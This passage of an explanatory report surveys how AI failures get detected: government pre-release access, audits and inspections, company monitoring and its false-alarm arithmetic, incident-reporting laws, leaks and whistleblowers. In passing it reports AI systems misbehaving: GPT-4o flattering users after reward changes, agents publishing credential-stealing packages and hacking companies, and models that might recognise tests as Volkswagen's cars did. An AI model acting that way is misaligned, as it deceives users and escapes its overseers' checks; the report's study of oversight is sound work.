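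The federal government has applied more direct pressure and explained itself less. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to license models. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

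Access before release is valuable because officials can find a flaw before the public encounters it. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026), so the public cannot tell which flaws officials look for or what would lead them to hold a model back. The Commission, by contrast, must give its legal basis and reasons when it asks for access, and companies can challenge its fines in court.

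### One problem or seventeen

There is little data on how well officials find breaches of AI rules, but New York City provides some. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a bias audit of software they use to make hiring or promotion decisions. According to AI Audits USA, the auditor divides the share of each group that the software selects by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

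In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city did little to look for violations itself. It also handled complaints inconsistently and kept incomplete records of them, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

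The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. Both groups looked at the companies directly, so the comparison shows how much the quality of a review can matter, not whether inspection works better than waiting for complaints. If all 17 problems were real and the city's one was among them, the city caught about 6% of them. A yearly review with that catch rate would take an average of 16.5 years to find a given problem.

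The true catch rate could be higher, since the Comptroller's staff called the 17 problems only potential, and one company may account for several of them. The problems are also possible breaches of the law's requirements, and a breach does not necessarily mean that the software is biased. An employer could break the law by failing to obtain an audit of software that treats everyone fairly, while one that obtains its audit on time could still use software that discriminates in a way the ratios do not measure.

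Even so, these were among the easier things for a regulator to check. It is harder to establish whether a model would sabotage the training of its successor than whether an employer has obtained an audit. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so a similar later review could show whether officials find more when they check more carefully.

### Random inspections of workplaces

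A regulator can find many problems without making anyone safer if companies ignore the findings or fix only what is on the inspector's list. Whether inspections reduce harm is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. A factory inspected after a bad accident may well have fewer injuries the next year because the bad year was unusual. If inspectors choose the most dangerous factories, these may still have more injuries afterwards than uninspected ones.

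California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which avoids both difficulties. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces the agency picked with 409 similar ones it could have picked but didn't. Levine (2012) told a US House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

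A 9% reduction is modest, but it is good evidence that inspections can prevent harm and not just record it. It may also understate what an inspection agency achieves, because the firms in the comparison group were eligible for a visit too, and some may have repaired dangerous machines in case an inspector came. The study measures the effect of being inspected in a state that has inspectors, so it cannot show how many injuries there would be without them.

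The result is hard to apply to AI. Workplace inspectors have written rules and can see that a saw has no guard, and injuries are common enough to count. Nobody could run the same trial on frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and the worst harms are rare or have never happened. A trial might be possible for lesser failures. For example, a regulator could inspect a random half of the companies that use AI to screen job applicants, and later compare their error rates with those of the other half.

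Random selection would help regulators even without a formal trial. Inspectors who visit only after complaints or incidents cannot tell how common the flaws they find are at other companies. Some random visits would let them estimate this and give companies with a clean public record a reason to stay prepared.

### Who should do the inspecting

When the AI Office's powers took effect in August 2026, the unit that uses them had 36 people, according to The Next Web. Agence Europe reported earlier that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, about one for each person in the unit.

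METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working for 11 weeks. At that rate, 36 people could carry out 14 such reviews at once if they did nothing else. That would be enough to cover every leading developer, though METR examined only one main question at one company. The AI Office also has to write rules, read documents and defend its decisions. Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

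It can borrow some expertise from the scientific panel, most of whose members are academics appointed by the European Commission for renewable terms of 24 months. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. But part-time advisers cannot replace people who know how to search a model's activations or read a training log, and AI companies want to hire those people too. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Three people are too few to show a trend, but their moves illustrate the choice such experts have between government and industry.

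Private auditors can pay more than a government and may find it easier to keep up with the technology, but they usually need the companies' business or goodwill. A public inspector does not need to be invited back, so they can ask for embarrassing records and compare one company with another, which METR tried to avoid. Officials are also preferable when inspection requires legal powers, since few governments would let a private firm seal a competitor's offices or question its staff under threat of a penalty.

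Public inspectors have weaknesses too. The city officials who found one problem in 32 companies were independent of industry, but they were not thorough. Officials also answer to politicians, who may want to favour a national champion or punish a company that has criticised them. Secret criteria, like those in the federal framework, increase that danger. Officials also may not publish what they find. The Commission generally has to protect business secrets in the documents it obtains for its investigations, so the public could learn less from a Commission investigation than from METR's report on Anthropic.

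The Commission's power to appoint outside experts combines some advantages of both. The experts can come from private organisations, but the Commission selects them, defines the task and can compel the company to cooperate. The Commission could also have a second team repeat some of the first team's tests, as in the Gujarat trial. New York's figure of 17 came from a similar check, by one public body on the work of another.

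## Continuous monitoring and incident reports

Officials see a company's AI systems only when they ask to, but the company can monitor the systems continuously, as long as people use them through computers it controls. It can also block an answer or close an account within minutes.

### From a log to a decision

Monitoring starts with a record of what happened, because nobody can later search for something the log left out. A chatbot's log might hold the user's messages, the model's answers, the time and the account. An agent's log would also need to show which commands it ran and which files and websites it opened.

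No staff could read millions of conversations a day, so software picks out the ones worth reading. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several tools for this, including classifiers, programs trained to sort text or images into categories, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. OpenAI also responds to reports from users, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

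Trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation, along with what came before it and the account's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer it for further review, and banned users can appeal. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk against set criteria. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

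Hash-matching finds only images that somebody has already identified, while a classifier can find new material. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them. A classifier for new material produced 2,018, though nobody knows how much new material it missed.

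OpenAI notes that a message may look harmless by itself while a pattern across several conversations is worrying, so software that scores each message separately will miss some misuse.

### Ten thousand false alarms

In the worked example, 100 of the chatbot's 10 million daily conversations are harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it produces 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reviewers open will therefore involve a harmful conversation, even though the classifier labels about 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

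This is the base-rate problem. If p is the share of conversations that are harmful, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the fraction of alerts that are true is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When harmful conversations are very rare (p is small), the false positive rate f matters far more than the detection rate s. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful conversations, with f unchanged, would still raise 10,000 false alarms. If it caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless conversations, it would raise about 1,000.

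At three minutes per alert, reviewing the original classifier's alerts would take about 63 people working eight hours a day. The company could first have a slower, more thorough model check the flagged conversations. If that model kept 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would get 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones, which one person could read in about nine hours. But 19 of the 100 harmful conversations would never reach a person. The calculation assumes that the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If both flag crime fiction as planning a crime, the second will remove fewer false alarms.

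How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what it does with an alert. Users might tolerate software that blocked every flagged answer and so wrongly interrupted one harmless conversation in 1,000, but they would be much less likely to tolerate a system that called the police that often.

Companies rarely publish their false alarm rates. The nearest public figures are for appeals. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. A year earlier, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) listed 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals, or about 3%. The rise could mean that the company made more mistakes as it banned over sixteen times as many accounts, or that it became more willing to admit them. Neither percentage is an error rate for all bans, because some innocent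 people don't appeal and operators of fake accounts may open new ones instead.

### What monitoring finds best

Monitoring is particularly good at catching misuse, because only the company has a full record of what the user asked its model to do. Someone whose email account is hacked may discover the break-in without learning that the hacker used an AI system.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company has disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including networks used for scams, hacking and covert propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation that spread political messages through fake journalists and a think tank. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance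 and biological misuse. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies "where appropriate".

Some misuse becomes visible only when a company compares many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of using Claude's answers to train their own models. The developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account, and many of those exchanges could have looked like ordinary use. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their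 operations, a trend that an individual victim couldn't have spotted.

These reports show that monitoring catches serious misuse, but they can't show what share it catches, because nobody has a count of the cases that went unnoticed. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic states that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

Cases can also begin with leads from outside the company. In 2026 OpenAI shut down a scam operation based in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for fake investments and romances. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the investigation began after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* likewise lists outside partners and public information among its sources of leads. Criminals often combine several services, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that they may use different companies' models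 at different stages. Each company then has only part of the evidence, and that part may look innocent.

Monitoring can also reveal drift, a gradual change in how well a system works as its users or the world around it change. But drift is hard to detect. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants wanted to know how to tell when a model is out of date. To do so, a company needs a baseline from when the system worked well and a rule for how large a change should trigger a review.

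Monitoring an AI system also requires knowing which of its answers were right, and that information is often late, expensive or unavailable. A bank that uses a model to approve loans may wait years to learn which borrowers default, and it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

The NIST report divides monitoring into six kinds according to what a company wants to know:

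- whether the system still does its job (functionality)
- whether the service runs reliably (operational)
- how people interact with it (human factors)
- whether anyone can attack or misuse it (security)
- whether it follows laws and rules (compliance)
- how it affects society (large-scale impacts)

A company can do one kind of monitoring well and neglect another. For example, software that catches hackers won't detect that a chatbot has started to agree with everything its users tell it.

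### Five days of flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI traces the problem to training, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well on several reward signals combined. The company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

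Before the release, the model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the good scores over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

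The A/B test was a poor way to detect flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had used in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on such a test. The testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI had said it should.

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It studied usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the flaw and about five to remove the update.

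Users had meanwhile reported that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI says user feedback was among the signals it was monitoring, so it is hard to say how much credit the company deserves, rather than its users, for detecting the problem.

Three days is much shorter than the 426 days for the yearly audit in the worked example. But this flaw was easy to see, and Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) put active users at 500 million. A flaw that only one user in a million encountered might have taken much longer to find. The remedy was also unusually quick. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that companies correcting a system already in use don't have time to retrain the whole model. OpenAI still had the old version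 and could restore it, but this didn't help anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the scores look good.

### When a company has to report

OpenAI's users could see the flattery themselves, but when a flaw shows only in a company's logs, officials depend on the company to report it. Several laws now require companies to report the worst cases.

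Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most capable models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

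In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) notes that the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to report an ordinary "incident", as opposed to a serious one, and doesn't define the term.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring software | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 if someone may have died; 2 for widespread infringements or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
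| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that a company can meet the EU's deadlines for high-risk systems with an incomplete first report and add to it later. For the most capable models, the deadlines come from the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that signatories must send further reports until they have resolved the incident. Signatories must also keep the reports for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

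The EU's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. It doesn't limit how long the company takes to notice, so a company that takes six months to notice a problem and two weeks to report it has met the deadline. Companies that monitor less will also find fewer incidents to report.

The larger difficulty is the definition of a serious incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote it for finished products and never adapted it when they added rules for the models inside those products. In the definition, "property" seems to mean physical objects. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers and steals passwords without damaging anything physical or violating fundamental rights, the incident may not count as serious.

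The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code asks signatories to report breaches that involved their model, directly or indirectly. LawAI finds this reading persuasive, but neither document binds the courts or settles how serious a breach has to be. It is also unclear whether the duty covers incidents that involve only unreleased models.

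Companies can interpret the duty narrowly. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. It did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty is at least part of the reason. A report on the RubyGems incident might have prompted the AI Office to ask how OpenAI contained its agents two months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

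California's definition is narrower in some ways. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and LawAI points out that three of them require physical harm to have happened. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or is injured. The category for catastrophic risks starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the developer judges that this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

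If a foreign government stole the weights of an unreleased model, the developer might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell California until that government had used them to hurt someone. A report at that point could help investigators, but nobody could get the weights back.

Even when an incident qualifies, the report can contain little detail. It has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't let the state's Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

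The governor has ordered officials to recommend changes, including a wider definition that covers loss of control. LawAI proposes making companies report observable events, such as a theft of model weights or a cyberattack by a model, whether or not they cause harm. Companies would also have to report near misses and maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid reporting by not looking. Broader rules would produce more reports about minor events, so officials would also face a base-rate problem. Because only a few companies build frontier models, that seems a smaller danger than receiving too few reports.

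LawAI also suggests rewarding companies for reporting incidents, as aviation does by exempting people who report them from some penalties. Rewards would help most with near misses, which outsiders are unlikely to discover and companies have little other reason to disclose.

### What the company watches and whom it tells

A company can monitor only where it keeps records. If it publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where the company won't see what they do with it. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer may also know little about how business customers use its model, because contracts and privacy law can stop those customers from sharing their logs. Even a single service's records may be scattered across many machines. Outside reviewers such as METR have found that developers'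 monitoring of their own AI agents is incomplete.

Other harms leave traces in the logs that nobody recognises. Rao and colleagues cite harm spread over thousands of people, each of whom suffers too little to notice. Their report collects practitioners' opinions and doesn't measure how common these problems are. Several participants thought the problems were harder to fix because companies have little incentive to share what they find.

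A company can also detect a danger in time and not report it. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged an account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. They decided the account did not meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so, and the company banned the user instead. On 10 February 2026 the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Sam Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

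The software and the reviewers both identified the right account almost eight months before the shooting. Nobody can know whether a report to the police would have prevented it. A lower threshold would also send the police reports on many people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and the employees in June did not have hindsight. But their decision affected a town that did not know it was being made.

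OpenAI now says its criteria are flexible enough to cover users who never mention a target, a method or a time, but it still sets those criteria itself. The incident laws would not have changed the decision, because they mostly apply after someone has been hurt. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national standard for when AI companies must alert the authorities about a user they have flagged.

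## Journalists, researchers, insiders and public criticism

Outsiders can expose a flaw that a company keeps to itself by testing the product, gathering complaints, obtaining records or receiving a leak. They don't need the company's permission to start, and they can publish what they find. But they usually see less than an auditor or inspector, and nobody makes sure they look in the right places.

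### Volkswagen's emissions

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars. Regulators tested new models on rollers in a laboratory, but the engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In May 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

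Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and to reduce emissions fully only during the test. A road test revealed the higher emissions because it measured the cars in real use. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed them, just as repeating a safety test may not expose an AI model that recognises the test.

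The engineers' sponsor had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe, so the engineers were not looking for a cheat. The measurements didn't show why emissions were so high, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It recalled cars for a software update, but when California's regulator tested the update, it did little to reduce emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American officials made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

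About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The first ones sold in America were 2009 models, so the flaw had existed for about five years when the engineers published their results, and regulators took another 16 months to get the company to admit it. Outsiders found the flaw with a small budget and two of the company's cars, but only officials with power over sales could make the company explain it.

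Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way by giving it ordinary work, but they can't test one that its developer uses only internally. The developer can also see the testers' requests and close their accounts, whereas Volkswagen didn't know where the engineers were driving.

### Complaints, public records and leaks

Complaints can reveal a pattern that no single user can see. In February 2022 *The Washington Post* analysed complaints to the American road safety regulator about Teslas that braked suddenly for no reason while driver-assistance software was in use. It found 107 complaints in three months, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. Two weeks later the regulator opened an investigation of about 416,000 cars. By May it had 758 reports, and it ordered Tesla to hand over records.

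A single driver might have blamed a shadow or a loose sensor, but the complaints together showed that many drivers had the same problem. They did not show how often it happened per mile or what caused it. Publicity can also increase complaints when the cars have not changed, so the rise after February is weaker evidence than the rise before it.

In 2016, ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that estimated defendants' risk of reoffending. Its reporters used public records to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and to check who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who were not charged, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The developer, Northpointe, responded that its ratings were about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of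 white defendants rated medium or high risk did reoffend.

Both sets of figures were correct, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they could be. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, c the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. In a group of N people, the program flags cpN reoffenders and therefore cpN/v people altogether. Subtracting the first number from the second gives the number of people it flags wrongly. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

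c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If a program flags the same share of reoffenders in two groups, and the same share of the people it flags in each group reoffend, the group with the higher reoffending rate must have a higher false positive rate. Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of another reoffend, the program flags 70% of reoffenders in each, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It then wrongly flags about 47% of the first group's non-reoffenders and 31% of the second's. In ProPublica's data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the program could not satisfy both definitions of fairness unless it predicted perfectly.

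Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom based in the Netherlands, used public-records laws to ask governments across Europe for details of the software that chooses which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Most would not release them, but Rotterdam eventually supplied its model and code, and by mistake included the training data, which covered 12,707 people. Working with the magazine *WIRED*, the reporters ran the model on different profiles to see what changed the score. They reported in 2023 that the model used 315 pieces of information about each person, and that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

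The reporters therefore had white-box access and much outside-the-box access, more than many auditors of frontier models get. But Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after outside reviewers criticised it, so the investigation explained the flaw but came too late to end the harm sooner. Public-records laws also apply mainly to governments. Journalists can't use them to demand a private developer's training data, though they may be able to get documents the developer has given to a public body.

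Leaks can reveal more about what happens inside private companies. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of internal rules for Meta's chatbots. Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters story, reports that the rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also allowed false medical information and, in some circumstances, statements that demean people because of their race. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

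*The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Anyone testing the chatbots could have discovered this, and might have concluded that Meta's safeguards had failed. The document showed that Meta had told its staff to treat some of this behaviour as acceptable, and testing the chatbots could not have shown who approved it.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter that Meta made the change only when the report became public, but in either case the reporting prompted it. Meta declined to give Reuters the new rules, so outsiders couldn't check the whole revision. Hawley (2025), a Republican senator, then wrote to the company demanding every draft and version of the rules, a list of the products they governed, and an account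 of who approved them and how long they were in force. As with Volkswagen, outsiders gave officials a reason to demand records they had not known to ask for.

### Who finds problems first

These cases show that outsiders can find serious flaws, but not how often they find them first. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The organisations involved had detected only 24 (5%) through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases had revealed the other 456.

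The share of incidents found by outsiders is almost certainly too high as an estimate for all incidents, because the database includes only those that became public. If a company finds a fault in its logs and repairs it before anyone complains, there may be nothing for the database to record, whereas a journalist who finds the same fault aims to publish it.

The size of this bias depends on how much more likely an incident is to become public when outsiders find it. The database contains 19 externally detected incidents for each internally detected one. If outside detection made publicity 19 times as likely, companies would have found half of all incidents, and if it made publicity 100 times as likely, they would have found 84%. Nobody knows the true multiplier, so the 5% figure is compatible with companies finding anything from a small minority to a large majority of incidents.

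Mumtaz and colleagues also excluded malicious misuse, such as scams and impersonation, where companies' monitoring seems to work best. Their "external" group includes regulators, so it is broader than outside observation. Still, the 480 incidents show that when the public learns of an AI failure, the company's own monitoring is rarely reported to have discovered it.

The study also found evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires in 87.5% of internally detected incidents and 5.3% of the others, but this result needs even more care. The researchers suggest that internal monitoring may improve compliance, though they warn that well-run organisations may simply do both. However, the software that coded the reports counted the way an incident was detected as part of the evidence of monitoring, so the two measures would tend to agree even if monitoring had no effect on anything else.

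Researchers have studied corporate fraud for longer than AI risks. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked at cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and concluded that no single kind of watchdog dominates fraud detection. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that seemed frivolous and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who set off the events that exposed the fraud. For Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually calls the whistleblower.

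Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged corporate frauds. Outsiders or individual employees exposed 152 of them, and the companies' own management or boards revealed the rest. Employees exposed 17% of the 152, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, about 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to almost a quarter.

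After the Enron scandal, a new professional standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of detections rose from 6% to 24%. Much else changed in that period, but the rise suggests that auditors find more fraud when looking for it is clearly their job. Similarly, an AI auditor hired only to assess the quality of a company's tests may miss a problem that a wider assignment would have led them to investigate.

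The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body of fraud investigators, has published more recent figures. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people stole from or otherwise defrauded the organisations they worked for.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
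| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips about fraud and customers 21%. About 83% of the organisations had external audits of their accounts, but these audits were the first to expose only about 2% of frauds. Tips exposed far more frauds than monitoring did, but took longer to do so. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way of reporting typically found frauds after 11 months, and those without one after 17 months, though organisations with hotlines may also be better run in other ways.

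External audits may still be useful despite these numbers. They may deter fraud, and their main purpose is to check the accounts, not to catch an employee who pads expenses. The cases also come from investigators who chose to submit them, and ACFE acknowledges that they don't represent all fraud.

The comparison between fraud and AI is weakest when nobody knows about a model's flaw. A person who commits fraud knows about it, and colleagues may notice new habits or missing papers, but a model can have a dangerous tendency that no employee has seen. Tips should therefore be better at exposing problems that companies know about and conceal, such as an ignored test result, than undiscovered flaws in a model's weights.

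### What insiders can reveal

Employees often come across evidence at work that they can give to people outside the company who can publish it or act on it. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information made a potential whistleblower 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. That advantage disappeared when they gave more weight to the largest cases, perhaps because outsiders find a big enough story worth the effort of investigating.

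Gibson argues in *A.I. regulations doomed to fail without whistleblower protections* that governments and the public too often learn of problems in technology companies only through whistleblowers. Gibson works for an organisation that supports whistleblowers, but her main example is a good one. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released documents showing that the company had played down harms from its products, including worse body image among teenagers. Outside researchers could have studied teenagers, but that wouldn't have shown them what Facebook already knew.

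In the autumn of 2026, several insiders at AI companies spoke out or lost their jobs. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his warning. One, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The other, Samuel Marks, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

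*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. But the developers had already announced the clearest incidents that Marks cited, in which models hacked into real companies during tests. Although the researchers' estimates of extinction risk are judgements, the researchers added evidence about what people inside the companies believed, which matters when a company's public statements sound more confident than its staff.

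David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned over the way the company worked. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he believed AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush between launches left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that fixing problems after release "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. One of his examples was the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI had already disclosed. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety measures.

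Robinson's account gives a regulator or reviewer something to check, such as how much time passed between the last safety test and each launch, and whether anyone asked for a delay. An outsider can't confirm from an essay that a culture is broken. Specific documents would have let readers check the account themselves, but releasing them would have exposed Robinson to much greater legal risk.

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they allegedly gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers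 it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Public accounts don't establish whether the information concerned a danger or something that OpenAI had good reason to protect. Either way, other employees now know that they can lose their jobs for sharing information with a safety group.

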